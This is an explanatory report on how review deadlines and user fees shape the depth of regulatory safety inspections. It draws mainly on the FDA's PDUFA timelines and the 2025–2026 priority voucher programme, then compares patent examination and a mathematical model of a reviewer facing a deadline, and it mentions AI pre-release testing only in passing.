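# Review deadlines and user fees: how they limit the depth of safety inspections

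## What inspection depth, review deadlines and user fees are

In many industries, a company may not sell a new product until a public body has examined and approved it. This applies to prescription drugs, some medical devices, airliners and nuclear reactors. The examination takes time and skilled people, so someone has to decide how long it may take and who pays for it. Two common answers are a review deadline, which is a date by which the examiner should decide, and a user fee, which is a charge on the regulated companies that funds the body reviewing their products. The US Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA) combined the two. Drug companies pay the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the FDA commits to acting on their applications within set times. Anyone planning to test AI models before release faces the same two choices.

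### Inspection depth

Inspection depth is how much a reviewer examines independently before deciding. It covers the data they reanalyse, the tests they run and the questions they pursue to an answer. It differs from strictness, since a reviewer can approve after months of investigation or refuse after a brief look.

The flu drug Relenza illustrates inspection depth unusually clearly, because two regulators reviewed much the same evidence at very different depths. Its maker, Glaxo Wellcome, applied in the late 1990s to the FDA and, for the European Union, to Sweden's Medical Products Agency. *Why European and United States drug regulators are not speaking with one voice* (Mulinari and Davis, 2017) compared the two reviews using the agencies' own documents. The company's case rested on three large trials. Among patients who actually had influenza, the drug cut the median time to relief by 2.5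 days in the European trial and 1.5 days in the southern hemisphere trial. In the North American trial, the largest of the three, the gain was one day and was not statistically significant.

The FDA's statistician on the application, Michael Elashoff, reran the North American numbers with other tests and other outcome measures, and the apparent benefit disappeared in most of them. He then found that the three trials differed by more than chance would explain. A plausible reason was that use of paracetamol and cough medicine was almost twice as high in the North American trial as in the European one. His colleagues read individual patients' forms and found signs that doctors had applied the label "high risk" inconsistently. So the FDA turned down the company's offer to pool the three trials, which would have combined the weak result with the others to produce a respectable average.

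In Sweden, one clinician did the primary review without a statistician, working largely from the company's summary tables. The clinician sent the company 42 questions, two of them about the North American trial. The company replied without new data to explain the gap, and the agency marked the point as resolved. European labels later included a pooled analysis and a claim that Relenza reduces complications of flu, which the FDA has never accepted. Both regulators approved the drug, the FDA despite a 13–4 vote against it by its advisers, so the depth of review changed the label but not whether the drug was sold. This is one drug, and the Swedish assessor declined to be interviewed, but the difference in review methods is well documented.

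Relenza also shows why depth is hard to measure. The Swedish review would have scored quite well on the number of questions asked, but the number the reviewer followed to an answer is more informative. The share of raw data reanalysed is a better guide. FDA reviews often include such reanalyses, according to *A Taxpayer-Funded Clinical Trials Registry and Results Database*, and Turner (2005), in *Correction/Clarification about FDA Review Documents*, adds that reviewers typically go back to the original trial plan to check that the company has not changed its hypothesis after seeing the results. Reviewer hours are easier to collect. The FDA's drug and biologics centres introduced modern time reporting in 2018 and 2019 to forecast how many staff they will need, according to the FDA's *Resource Capacity Planning and Modernized Time Reporting Implementation Plan*. But hours measure effort, and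 a reviewer can spend them on paperwork. The number of months from application to decision is the most quoted measure and the worst, because nobody may be working on the file for many of those months.

### What depth depends on

Review capacity, meaning the skilled staff, equipment and money available for each application, determines how much work fits into a given time. Suppose a thorough review takes 4,000 hours and each reviewer can give it 150 hours a month. Two reviewers need a little over 13 months and six need about four and a half, so a shorter review by more people need not be shallower. Real teams take somewhat longer, since a physician cannot interpret a reanalysis that the statistician has not finished, and new staff took about two years to become productive, as Woodcock and Junod report in *PDUFA Lays the Foundation*, the FDA's own history of the fees. Better equipment also speeds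 up reviews. Henkel (1995) reported in *User Fees to Fund Faster Reviews* that in a 1994 pilot the FDA approved electronic applications 11 months faster than similar ones on paper.

Staff and time achieve little unless reviewers have access to the evidence and the skill to analyse it. Companies applying to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) ordinarily send summaries, or patient records as PDF listings, and EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation* acknowledges that this can hinder analysis. In 2022 the agency began a pilot in which companies volunteered patient-level data in a usable format. After five applications, 83% of the participants surveyed saw some benefit, according to EMA's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation*. They reported that reviewers understood the evidence better and sent companies fewer questions because they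 could work out some answers themselves, but that European regulators lacked enough people trained in statistical programming and biostatistics. These are opinions from a small group of volunteers, but like the Relenza case, they suggest that a regulator can have the legal right to request raw data, as European regulators already do, without having anyone available to analyse it.

### Deadlines, minimum windows and goals

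A decision deadline is the latest time by which a reviewer must act or face a penalty. A minimum testing window is the least time an evaluator must have with a product before the company may release it. An evaluator might reach day 60 with one alarming result still unexplained. If day 60 is a decision deadline, the evaluator has to settle the matter somehow or face the penalty for being late. If it is the end of a minimum window, the evaluator can keep investigating, but the company can also release the product unless it needs the evaluator's consent as well. The window guarantees only time, so an evaluator without access or staff to run the tests can still learn very little.

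Penalties for lateness vary a good deal. The harshest is automatic approval if the agency does not respond in time. Woodcock and Junod write that in 1983 senior staff at the FDA's device centre described some of their filings as in effect approved if the agency did not respond within a specified period.

Performance goals for drug reviews turned out to have more force than the legal deadline, although they are the weaker instrument. US law required the FDA to review most new drug applications within 180 days, but by 1992 the average review took over three times as long, according to BIO's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Background*, a paper from the biotechnology industry's trade association. The time goals that came with the fees are not in the drug law. David Kessler, then FDA commissioner, set them out in letters to two congressional committee chairs, and Congress only referred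 to those letters in the findings of the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2008). The FDA and industry now negotiate a new commitment letter every five years, and Congress has generally accepted the terms unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). Under the letter, each application gets a goal date, by which the FDA has committed to act.

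The FDA has met these goals far better than it met the statutory deadlines. One reason, according to Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who studies the agency, in Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?*, is that missing a date hurts the FDA's reputation more than its finances, because investors, financial analysts and patient groups start to weigh in when a deadline comes up. Negotiating with the same companies every five years presumably helps too, since the FDA's record is then up for discussion.

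### Four ways of charging

Each method of charging ties the reviewing agency's income to something different. With a fee per application, the company pays to have its product reviewed. Under the 1992 Act, it paid half on submission and half when the FDA sent its action letter, whether that letter approved the drug or listed deficiencies. The FDA therefore earned as much from a refusal as from an approval, and it earned nothing more for extra work on a hard case. Revenue also rises and falls with the number of applications, which makes it difficult to rely on the fees to pay staff.

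Annual fees on companies already in the market bring in steadier revenue than application fees, so the FDA's negotiators arranged for only a third of the money to come from applications and the rest from annual charges on factories and products already on sale. Congress later replaced the two annual charges with a single one.

Some regulators bill by the hour instead, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for reactor applications. The fees then cover the extra work of a deeper inspection, but the applicant has a reason to contest each additional question because it is billed for the time the question takes.

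In the fourth arrangement, the company chooses and pays its inspector. Makers of many medical devices in Europe hire "notified bodies", the organisations that certify devices there, and one that is more thorough than its rivals may lose the customer. A company can also pay for an inspector it doesn't choose. In 2002 Congress allowed biotechnology companies to request an independent consultant for an FDA review, with the company paying and the FDA making the selection. No company used the scheme, and it was gone by the 2007 renewal.

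### Two kinds of error

False approval means approving a product that a full examination would have stopped. The opposite error is wrongly delaying or refusing a good product. Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, use the statistical terms Type I and Type II errors for these, and give a famous drug as an example of each.

Carpenter and Ting use the painkiller Vioxx as their example of false approval. Merck withdrew it in September 2004 after a trial showed a doubled rate of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA epidemiologist, linked it to between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths from 1999 to 2003. Their example of delay is the beta-blockers, a class of heart drug that reached American patients late. One critic, William Wardell, estimated that the late arrival of a single beta-blocker led to over 10,000 American deaths a year, but Carpenter and Ting note that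 the estimate lacked a rigorous statistical method and that they knew of no replication.

A false approval usually comes to light late, because trials enrol far fewer people than later take the drug, and the harm may show only after wide use. An approval isn't false if any review would have missed the harm, but such cases are hard to identify in practice. Posicor, a blood-pressure drug, was withdrawn in June 1998 after less than a year on the market. By then, nearly a quarter of a million patients had taken it, and reports had linked it to dangerous interactions with at least 25 other drugs. Some of those problems had come up at an FDA advisory meeting before approval. Delay, by contrast, does harm from the first day, and the applicant always knows about it. Before PDUFA, the FDA estimated that each month of review cost a manufacturer $10 million.

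Critics of the FDA describe the opposite asymmetry. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs* argues that the victims of a bad drug can be identified and shown on television, while a patient who dies for want of an unapproved drug may never have heard of it. The essay quotes Henry Miller, a former FDA official whose team was ready to recommend approval of recombinant human insulin after four months in the early 1980s. Miller's supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign, worried about how such a quick approval would look if anything went wrong. Both accounts can be right, because they describe different people at different times. A mistaken approval draws strong public blame once it is discovered, so a reviewer with no deadline has a strong reason to wait. Pressure to decide sooner comes from companies, and from patients when they are organised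 enough to know what they are missing. The essay names the AIDS patients of the 1980s as the exceptional case.

### The bargain of 1992

By the late 1980s the FDA took a median of 29 months to decide on a new drug. According to BIO, more than 70% of new medicines went on sale abroad first, a gap critics called the "drug lag". Companies were partly to blame because they sent in unfinished applications, some with blank pages for studies still under way, to start the review clock. Woodcock and Junod also describe a process that nobody was managing, in which a division might take years to open an application and then put it aside while another group finished its part.

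Budget officials had urged the FDA to charge fees since the 1950s. For three decades it refused, arguing that drug review served the public and not the companies, and a 1983 internal study warned that companies would gain influence once they paid substantial fees. In 1985, as federal deficits squeezed its budget, the FDA reversed itself and proposed a rule to charge for drug applications. From that year, the White House also proposed fees in every budget to replace tax money. Congress rejected them every year and restored the budget, sometimes so late that FDA staff received letters warning of layoffs. Senator Ted Kennedy feared that industry would come to control the agency. The companies objected too, mainly because the money would go toward the federal deficit without speeding up reviews.

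During the AIDS crisis, protesters carried tombstones to FDA headquarters and lay down as if dead, and officials came to accept that a slow review could also kill. The protests gave the FDA a reason to work faster but no money to do it, so Third Way's *Ten Things You Need to Know About the FDA User Fee Reauthorizations* seems to oversimplify when it credits the crisis with giving birth to PDUFA. The money became available when the drug industry dropped its opposition to user fees. Gerald Mossinghoff, who headed the industry's trade association, had come from the Patent Office, which was funded entirely by fees, and he could see that an underfunded FDA was bad for business. The association set four conditions: the fees had to add to public funding rather than replace it, go only to the review of drugs and biologics, be reasonable in size, and form part of a long-term commitment to change the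 review process. The initial application fee was about $100,000, which a company would recover many times over if its drug were approved even one month sooner.

Kennedy came to support the Act, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on 29 October 1992. In return for paying fees, the industry had insisted on measurable time goals. The main goal was that by 1997 the FDA would review 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of priority applications (those for drugs offering a significant advance) within six. The FDA's negotiators refused to make individual reviewers accountable for meeting the deadlines. They also insisted that the goals be for acting on an application, not approving it, so a timely refusal would count as a success.

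## How the drug review clock works

The 1992 agreement gave the FDA a deadline, and later agreements have set out in growing detail what should happen before it. The current rules are in the FDA's commitment letter, *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*. They are most detailed for new molecular entities (drugs whose active ingredient the FDA has not approved before) and for new biological products such as antibodies and gene therapies. Suppose a company submits a standard application for a new molecular entity on 2 January 2026.

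### From submission to filing

At least two months before applying, a company normally meets the FDA to agree on what a complete application will contain. A few minor parts, such as updated figures on how long the drug keeps in storage, can arrive up to 30 days late, but the full report of a large clinical trial cannot. These rules leave companies little room to start the clock by sending in blank pages, as they used to.

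For the next 60 days the FDA checks whether the application is complete enough to review. If it isn't, the agency refuses to file it. The company can insist on a review anyway, but then the FDA generally won't ask it questions or read anything it adds, and if the agency rejects the application, a second attempt gets no goal date. If the application passes the initial check, the ten-month review clock starts on 3 March. By 17 March, day 74, the FDA writes to the company with the problems it has already found, a timetable, and its preliminary plans for an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts whose vote does not bind the agency.

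### The months of analysis

Most of the in-depth review happens next. Physicians read the trial reports and individual patients' records, statisticians rerun the main results, and other specialists examine the animal studies, the dosing and the manufacturing data. Each writes a primary review, which a more senior colleague checks in a secondary review. Around the middle of the cycle, the team meets to compare findings. Within about two weeks, its project manager calls the company to pass on significant issues and safety concerns and to ask for missing information. Meanwhile, inspectors visit factories, laboratories and some of the trial clinics to check that the company can make the drug reliably and that the trial records are sound.

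The FDA plans to finish the primary and secondary reviews before the late-cycle meeting, where the official who will sign the decision discusses the remaining deficiencies with the company. The table gives the latest dates the FDA aims for, with a priority application submitted on the same day for comparison.

| Step | Standard review | Priority review |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | 2 January 2026 | 2 January 2026 |
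| Filing decision, start of clock | 3 March | 3 March |
| Late-cycle meeting, if there is no advisory committee | 3 October | 3 July |
| Inspections finished | 2 November | 2 July |
| Advisory committee, if there is one | 3 November | 23 July |
| Goal date | 3 January 2027 | 3 September 2026 |

A standard review lasts a year from submission, but reviewers have about nine months to reach their conclusions, seven of them after filing. A priority review is four months shorter. The analysis is shortened by three months and the closing stage by one, while the filing check stays the same length.

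### The closing stage

After the late-cycle meeting, the company has about two months before the goal date to fix any problem inspectors find at a factory. The FDA and the company also have to agree on the label, which states who should take the drug, at what dose and with what warnings. They usually negotiate the wording in the final weeks. In the Relenza case, the deeper review made a difference through the label, so haste at this stage can undo some of the earlier work.

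This timetable most limits what reviewers can do about questions that come up late. A statistician who notices an odd result in the fourth month can ask for more data, wait for the answer and run another test. If the same result turns up in the eleventh month, the team may have to hope for a quick reply, refuse the drug for now, or approve it and require the company to study the problem afterwards. For 80% of applications, the FDA aims to tell companies about required post-approval studies at least eight weeks before the goal date in standard reviews and six weeks in priority ones. So in the example it has to start deciding by early November which questions can wait until patients are taking the drug.

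### How the goals changed

The headline goal has covered 90% of applications throughout, but the number of months and the starting point have both moved.

| Agreement | Standard applications | Priority applications |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 12 months from submission, by 1997 | 6 months from submission, by 1997 |
| 1997 | 10 months from submission, phased in by 2002 | 6 months from submission |
| 2002 and 2007 | 10 months from submission | 6 months from submission |
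| 2012, 2017 and 2022, new molecular entities and new biologics | 10 months from the 60-day filing date | 6 months from the 60-day filing date |

The 2012 change gave reviewers two more months on new molecular entities, the most novel drugs. A standard review of these drugs is back to 12 months, as in 1992, and a priority review now gets eight months instead of six. In return, the FDA took on the mid-cycle and late-cycle meetings. For drugs that reuse a known active ingredient, the clock still starts on the day the application arrives.

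Each goal applies to a fiscal year's applications as a group, so the FDA can miss the deadline for one in ten and still meet the goal. In principle, this lets the agency take longer on the hardest applications.

### Late decisions, extensions and refusals

The FDA pays no fine for missing a goal date, and the drug does not win approval by default. But the agency publishes reports on its on-time decisions, the timeliness of its meetings and its staffing, according to American Action Forum's *Primer*. A poor record could damage the FDA's reputation and weaken its position at the next renewal, since its legal authority to collect the fees expires every five years. It would have to ask the companies for new terms and Congress for a new law while many of its reviewers' salaries depended on the outcome.

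The FDA may extend the goal date by three months, once per review cycle, if the company submits a major amendment, such as the report of a new clinical study or a substantial reanalysis of an old one. In the example, a large reanalysis arriving in November 2026 could move the goal date from 3 January to 3 April 2027, but another in March could not move it again. The FDA can also add three months if it needs to inspect a factory that the company left off its list.

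The FDA cannot extend the review clock by three months just because a reviewer has doubts or a statistician wants to keep working on the data already submitted. It can ask the company for a new analysis and extend the clock if a substantial one arrives. The agency has also agreed that, except in rare circumstances, it will extend only when the new material could resolve the outstanding problems and lead to approval in the same cycle. The rule therefore favours an application that is close to approval over one where more time would probably confirm the reviewers' worries.

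The FDA can also meet its goal by issuing a complete response, a letter declining to approve an application in its present form. Refusals have counted since 1992 because the FDA commits only to "review and act on" applications, which the current commitment letter defines as issuing an action letter after a complete review. If the FDA doesn't approve the application, it must list the specific deficiencies and, where appropriate, what the company must do about them. When the company resubmits, the FDA has a new goal of two months if the changes are small, such as a new draft label, and six months if they are larger. A drug could spend three years in refusals and resubmissions while the FDA met every goal.

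If reviewers aren't satisfied when the deadline arrives, they can issue a complete response instead of approving the drug. But they must complete a full review first, so they can't properly use it just to get more time. The FDA has also promised to minimize the number of review cycles. When a second cycle is needed, the company loses months of sales and the FDA has more work to do.

### The proposal for 2028 to 2032

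FDA and industry negotiators finished their technical talks on the next agreement in May 2026, according to American Action Forum's *Weekly Checkup* (2026). The FDA published the proposed letter in August. The letter keeps the existing review timelines, according to *PDUFA VIII*, a summary by the Michigan industry association MichBio. The main changes concern the crowded final stage of review, particularly factories.

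Under the new procedure described in Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), the FDA would tell a company after inspecting its factory if the findings might lead to a complete response. The company could then ask for a meeting to discuss the findings and its repairs. The FDA would try to resolve the findings by the goal date, but could choose to extend that date once, by three months. Companies could also ask for a meeting about their factories three to six months before applying. The FDA would give at least 60 days' notice when it needed to see the product being made.

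The extension would help when the drug is sound but the factory needs repair. Currently, a fault found two months before the goal date can force a refusal and a second review cycle, even if the company could fix it in four months. The extension would not help reviewers who are still unsure about a clinical trial.

The proposal also includes an outside study of first-cycle reviews, beginning in fiscal 2028. The contractor would look at when and why the FDA approved or refused new molecular entities and biologics, how often it extended the clock, and whether it told companies about problems early enough. The aim is to reduce avoidable refusals, missed dates and extensions. That is reasonable, but in a study built around this aim, the contractor could count a review as a success because it was quick and ended in approval. To learn about inspection depth, the contractor would also have to count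 reanalyses or follow the approved drugs for some years.

The draft is not yet in force. The FDA held a public meeting in September and took comments until 16 October 2026. The draft may still change, and Congress must renew the current authority before it expires on 30 September 2027, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The new Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers, will probably vote on the renewal.

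### Reviews in one to two months

As these talks began, the FDA started a much faster review track. In June 2025 Marty Makary, then its commissioner, announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, a pilot programme meant to shorten reviews from 10–12 months to one or two. Each voucher covers one specific product, and the company cannot sell it. FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* lists five priorities, at least one of which a product must serve to qualify: responding to a public health crisis, offering a breakthrough treatment, filling a large unmet medical need, bringing drug manufacturing to the United States, or making drugs more affordable.

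The short clock depends on starting early. Companies have to send manufacturing data and a draft label at least 60 days before the complete application, or 120 days if the FDA expects to inspect factories abroad, according to FDA's *FAQs*. The agency encourages them to send raw trial data early as well. It then does a shortened filing check and a review of one to two months. So the voucher moves forward the factory inspections and labelling that pile up at the end of an ordinary review, and the official review time leaves out some of the work. The FDA was already doing this on a smaller scale in a current pilot for new uses of approved drugs, in which companies send most of the data about two months before the clock starts.

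The usual review team examines the application and makes its own recommendation. A council of senior officials, chaired by the commissioner, then discusses it with the team and gives non-binding advice to the head of the relevant FDA centre, which still makes the decision. The commissioner does not vote on whether a drug should be approved. The council can have very little time to prepare. Under the FDA's staff manual, it meets one to two weeks before the target date and receives the background material through an official who need only have it three to five days before the meeting. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, noted this in a comment opposing the programme (CSPI, 2026).

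The dates are less firm than the publicity suggests. According to an FDA fact sheet, every stage is a flexible target, and review teams can ask the programme's leaders for more time. The approval standards are officially the same as for any other drug.

### What happened to the voucher drugs

The FDA awarded 22 vouchers. According to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026), which draws on a Reuters investigation, the agency had approved 12 of the drugs by November 2026, some of them at least eight months ahead of the ordinary schedule, and had refused one.

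How long the reviews took depends on when the count begins. CSPI found that the first seven approvals came an average of 102 days after the vouchers were announced, ranging from three days for the cancer drug Bizengri to 189 for Otarmeni, a gene therapy for hereditary deafness. These figures don't measure the review itself, because most of the work on Bizengri must have come before its voucher, and other companies received vouchers before their applications were complete.

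The first new molecular entity approved under the programme was Foundayo, Eli Lilly's obesity pill. According to FDA's *Action marks the fastest approval of an NME since 2002* (2026), the agency approved it on 1 April 2026, 50 days after filing and 294 days before its goal date of 20 January 2027. No new molecular entity had been approved faster since 2002. Under the ordinary rules, the goal date implies that the 60-day filing period began around 20 January 2026. Counted from then, the review took about ten weeks rather than seven, which is still remarkably quick for a drug that very large numbers of people may take.

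The refused drug was bitopertin, Disc Medicine's treatment for a rare disease that makes sunlight painful. The FDA turned it down in February 2026, about four months after the voucher. BioSpace's *Disc's FDA Rejection Raises Questions About Commissioner's Vouchers* (2026) reports that the review team had asked for more time in December, and that Vinay Prasad, who ran a different FDA centre from the one reviewing the drug, had signalled opposition to it. The application relied on the drug's ability to reduce a biomarker, a chemical in the blood, but the FDA judged that the company had not shown that lowering it helped patients.

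Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, told BioSpace that the refusal showed the system working. It does show that a voucher did not guarantee approval, but it is poor evidence that two months is long enough, since the reviewers needed about twice that. In October 2026, Disc reported that the drug had succeeded in a larger trial, giving patients 12.2 more hours of pain-free time in light than a placebo did (Smith, 2026, *Bitopertin Meets All Endpoints in Phase 3 APOLLO Trial for EPP*). The company expects a new decision by mid-2027. By then, patients will have lost more than a year of a drug that seems to work, but the FDA did not have the new trial's result in February.

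### Whether two months is enough

Commissioner Makary defended the voucher by arguing that ordinary reviews contain a lot of waiting. After the Foundayo approval, he credited "cutting idle time" and constant contact with the company, as quoted in Lachman Consultants' *First NME Approved Through Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Program* (2026). The argument is that a faster review is just as thorough if reviewers do the same work without the gaps. The claim about waiting is plausible, given how long applications used to sit untouched, but it is harder to judge from outside whether reviewers do the same work. The FDA has recorded reviewers' hours for several years, so it could compare the hours spent on voucher drugs with those spent on similar drugs under ordinary deadlines. CSPI asked for more basic information, a public list of the time from filing to decision for each voucher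 drug.

The FDA has sped up drug reviews before. In 2018 its cancer centre began Real-Time Oncology Review, in which companies send trial results as they become available. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's New Priority Voucher Pilot Program Has Landed* reports that a 2022 FDA analysis found a median time from submission to approval of 3.3 months, with a range of 0.4 to 5.9. But the cancer centre chose applications that suited a quick review. The trials had to measure something easy to interpret, such as survival, and the centre excluded applications if any part was likely to need extra time, for example for an advisory committee. The voucher programme did consider whether an application was ready and what risks were known, but it started from national priorities, such as a drug's price or the location of its factory, which don't affect how hard the drug's data are to analyse.

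Peter Stein, who ran the FDA's Office of New Drugs from 2018 until the staff cuts of April 2025, makes a similar distinction. At an industry conference in June 2026, he called the oncology scheme excellent for its purpose but described a two-month timeline as "almost like an insult to the FDA reviewers" (Eglovitch, 2026, in *DIA*). He argued that some months of review are not an unreasonable delay when companies spend 7 to 12 years developing a drug. He also objected that the programme set careful reviewers against a commissioner urging them to hurry, and gave a say to senior people who might know little about drug review.

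The comparison with development time shows that a longer review would be a tolerable delay, but not that it would find more safety problems. The point about pressure seems stronger, because an extension is less useful if the reviewer has to request it from the leaders who promised the fast decision.

Public Citizen's *The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Pilot Program* (2026) calls the timeline "unnecessarily and dangerously short" and urges the FDA to end the programme. The consumer group points out that Congress never authorised it and that the FDA awarded vouchers before asking for public comment. The group's best evidence on depth is a January 2026 Reuters report that the FDA had delayed two voucher reviews after its scientists raised concerns about safety and efficacy. The delays support the claim that two months is often unrealistic, but they also show that reviewers in those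 two cases could get more time when they found a problem.

Public Citizen and CSPI cite a 2017 study that found more safety-related label changes among drugs from the FDA's older expedited programmes. Public Citizen gives the increase as 48% and CSPI as 38%. The study cannot isolate the effect of a faster review because it covered drugs approved long before the voucher existed, and because many expedited drugs reach the market with less evidence.

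The programme also competed for staff. By Public Citizen's count, the FDA lost 3,859 employees in 2025 and another 473 in 2026. Those totals include people who never reviewed a drug, so the loss of review capacity is uncertain. But a two-month review needs several specialists to be free at once. CSPI cites news reports that the FDA's dermatology division had to work exclusively on bitopertin for a while and still asked for more time. This presumably delayed other companies' applications.

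Critics feared that political appointees would push weak drugs through review. Ten of the 22 voucher drugs belonged to companies that had made pricing deals with the White House, according to CSPI. In the best-documented dispute, however, Tracy Beth Høeg, then acting head of the FDA's drug centre, repeatedly overruled career staff during the review of Sanofi's diabetes drug Tzield and helped to block its approval, according to an internal memo that Public Citizen cites. Sanofi asked to leave the programme.

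### Where the programme stands

Makary left the FDA in May 2026, and the agency has awarded no vouchers since. On 12 November Reuters, citing six sources and internal documents, reported that the FDA had shelved the programme, according to pharmaphorum's *Are Makary's priority review vouchers about to be canned?* (2026). The Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, disputes this and says the pilot is continuing while the FDA studies comments from a June public hearing.

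The programme has lost most of what set it apart. The council has stopped meeting, and McGovern reports that new applications do not advance. Career scientists again control the timelines for the nine drugs still in the programme. The FDA approved five voucher drugs after Makary left, but the council did not vet the two most recent, Merck's cholesterol pill and a drug for pancreatic cancer. The cancer drug took about as long as breakthrough cancer treatments usually do. The FDA still has no permanent commissioner to settle the programme's future, because the White House withdrew its nominee, Heidi Overton, in November (Gardner, 2026, *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton*).

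## Why a deadline can lower the evidence a reviewer asks for

A shorter deadline may make reviewers miss things, as the voucher programme's critics feared, or only remove idle time, as Makary argued. Which of these happens depends on the agency and the deadline. The argument that a deadline lowers the evidence goes like this:

1. Examining a product takes time, and a reviewer who continues learns more.
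2. The deadline falls before the reviewer would have chosen to stop.
3. Missing the deadline costs the reviewer something.
4. The reviewer cannot cheaply avoid that cost by pausing the clock or refusing the product.
5. So the reviewer approves some products on less evidence than they would otherwise have wanted.

None of these steps requires anyone to lower the official standard or act in bad faith. If any of the first four is false for a particular agency, the conclusion does not follow there.

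### When a limit changes nothing

It is not obvious whether a given deadline is shorter than the time a reviewer would have chosen to take. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, imagine a university dean who forbids professors to spend more than 30 minutes on a term paper before grading it. The rule would change little or nothing if professors were already spending 15 minutes, but if they were spending an hour, it might shorten the grading and students might get less feedback.

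A professor might keep a paper for three weeks but spend only 20 minutes reading it. A rule requiring professors to return papers within a week would then help students without reducing the time spent reading. The FDA was partly in this position in the 1980s, when applications could sit unopened for years.

To tell these cases apart, we need to know how long reviewers would take without a deadline. The closest evidence for the FDA is a survey in the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA's Review Process for New Drug Applications* (2003). Of the FDA staff who replied, 58% called six months inadequate for a priority review, while 25% said the same of ten months for a standard one. Among those with at least five years at the agency, 40% said the process had become worse at allowing in-depth, science-based reviews, mainly for lack of time. Meetings of outside advisers on drug applications fell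 from 40 in 1998 to 23 in 2001. Companies were submitting fewer applications, but managers also said they had little time to hold the meetings.

Fewer than half of those surveyed replied, and people in most jobs would like more time. But general grumbling would have affected both answers, so the gap between them suggests that the six-month limit constrained most reviewers and the ten-month limit a minority. The survey doesn't show that bad drugs got through. Reviewers told the inspectors that they did not believe they were ignoring key information, and 64% were confident in the FDA's decisions on safety. The inspectors did not look for evidence of harm to the public.

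### The cost of being late

Agencies can miss many official deadlines without consequence. US federal agencies have missed more than 1,400 deadlines set by law (Mastrodimos 2023), and *Setting the Regulatory Agenda* (Bertelli and Doherty 2019) also describes such failures as regular. The FDA regularly missed its 180-day limit too. Such a deadline gives a reviewer almost no reason to settle for less evidence.

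Carpenter and colleagues argue that the goals introduced with user fees were different because a poor record of meeting them put tens of millions of dollars for staff at risk. An agency head who has to defend next year's budget will worry more about late decisions, which anyone can count, than about harm that may take years to appear.

The Inspector General suggested that the FDA consider adding one or two months to the standard ten-month review goal, and making the same extension when it called in outside advisers. Mark McClellan, then FDA commissioner, replied that the value of an extension "must always be balanced against the perception that FDA would be 'slowing down'", as quoted in California Healthline's *HHS OIG Says FDA Should Take Longer To Review New Prescription Drugs*.

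Individual reviewers face no formal penalty for lateness, so the pressure to meet deadlines comes from managers and colleagues. The HHS Office of Inspector General thought this pressure might discourage reviewers from raising scientific disputes that would slow a review. About a fifth of respondents said the FDA's work environment allowed differing scientific opinions to a small extent or not at all.

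### Ways out of the deadline

The fourth step is the most doubtful at the FDA, because reviewers use the three-month extension for major amendments. The Pink Sheet's *User Fee Extensions Are Key To CDER's First Cycle Review Success* reported that such amendments were replacing complete response letters when the FDA had a problem with an application.

Reviewers can also refuse an application. Carpenter and colleagues left unapproved drugs out of their study of FDA timing, partly because the incentives seemed different. A refusal just before the deadline often returns the work to the company, with much less risk to the FDA's reputation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) complains that the agency issues too many refusals, called complete response letters, for applications that ultimately prove approvable. This is consistent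 with reviewers refusing because they have run out of time, but it is weak evidence, since the Chamber is a business lobby and blames many of the refusals on factory problems.

Patent examiners cannot refuse as easily. US law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who cannot state proper grounds for rejection has to grant it. An examiner needs almost no justification to grant a patent, but has to search for earlier inventions and write an argument to reject one. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on each application.

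In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman measured how having less time affects patent examiners' decisions. Each promotion to a higher pay grade cuts an examiner's time per application by roughly 10 to 15%, so they followed individual examiners through these promotions, using over a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. Supervisors generally assign applications at random, and some other pay rises leave the time unchanged, which helped separate the effect of time from that of experience. When time fell by about half, the share of applications granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. Examiners searched less and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take the most work. Inventors granted patents after these shorter reviews were also less likely to win matching patents in Europe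 and Japan, where offices spend more on each application.

Hurried examiners seem to err mostly by approving applications they should reject. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, applicants they rejected were no more likely to appeal than those rejected by examiners with more time.

Drug reviewers start from the opposite presumption, since the company has to prove that its drug works. Time pressure should therefore push them less toward approval. But refusing a drug also takes work, because the FDA has to list specific deficiencies. This is easy for a reviewer who has documented a failed trial but harder for one who has noticed something odd and not yet explained it. The second case is probably where a deadline most lowers the evidence a reviewer asks for.

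### A model of a reviewer with a deadline

Carpenter and Grimmer (2009), in *The Downside of Deadlines*, put the argument into mathematics. Their reviewer examines a product of unknown quality, μ. Before starting, the reviewer believes that μ comes from a bell curve with average m and variance s. Evidence then accumulates at an average rate of μ, with random noise of variance σ² around it. If the evidence adds up to x by time t, the best estimate of quality is

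(m/s + x/σ²) / (1/s + t/σ²)

and the remaining uncertainty about it is

V(t) = 1 / (1/s + t/σ²).

In the second formula, 1/s represents what the reviewer knew at the start and t/σ² represents what they have learned since. V(t) falls as the review goes on, but more slowly when the evidence is noisy. The reviewer also watches for serious side effects, which occur at random. Each one sharply lowers the running assessment, and a stretch with fewer than expected raises it slightly.

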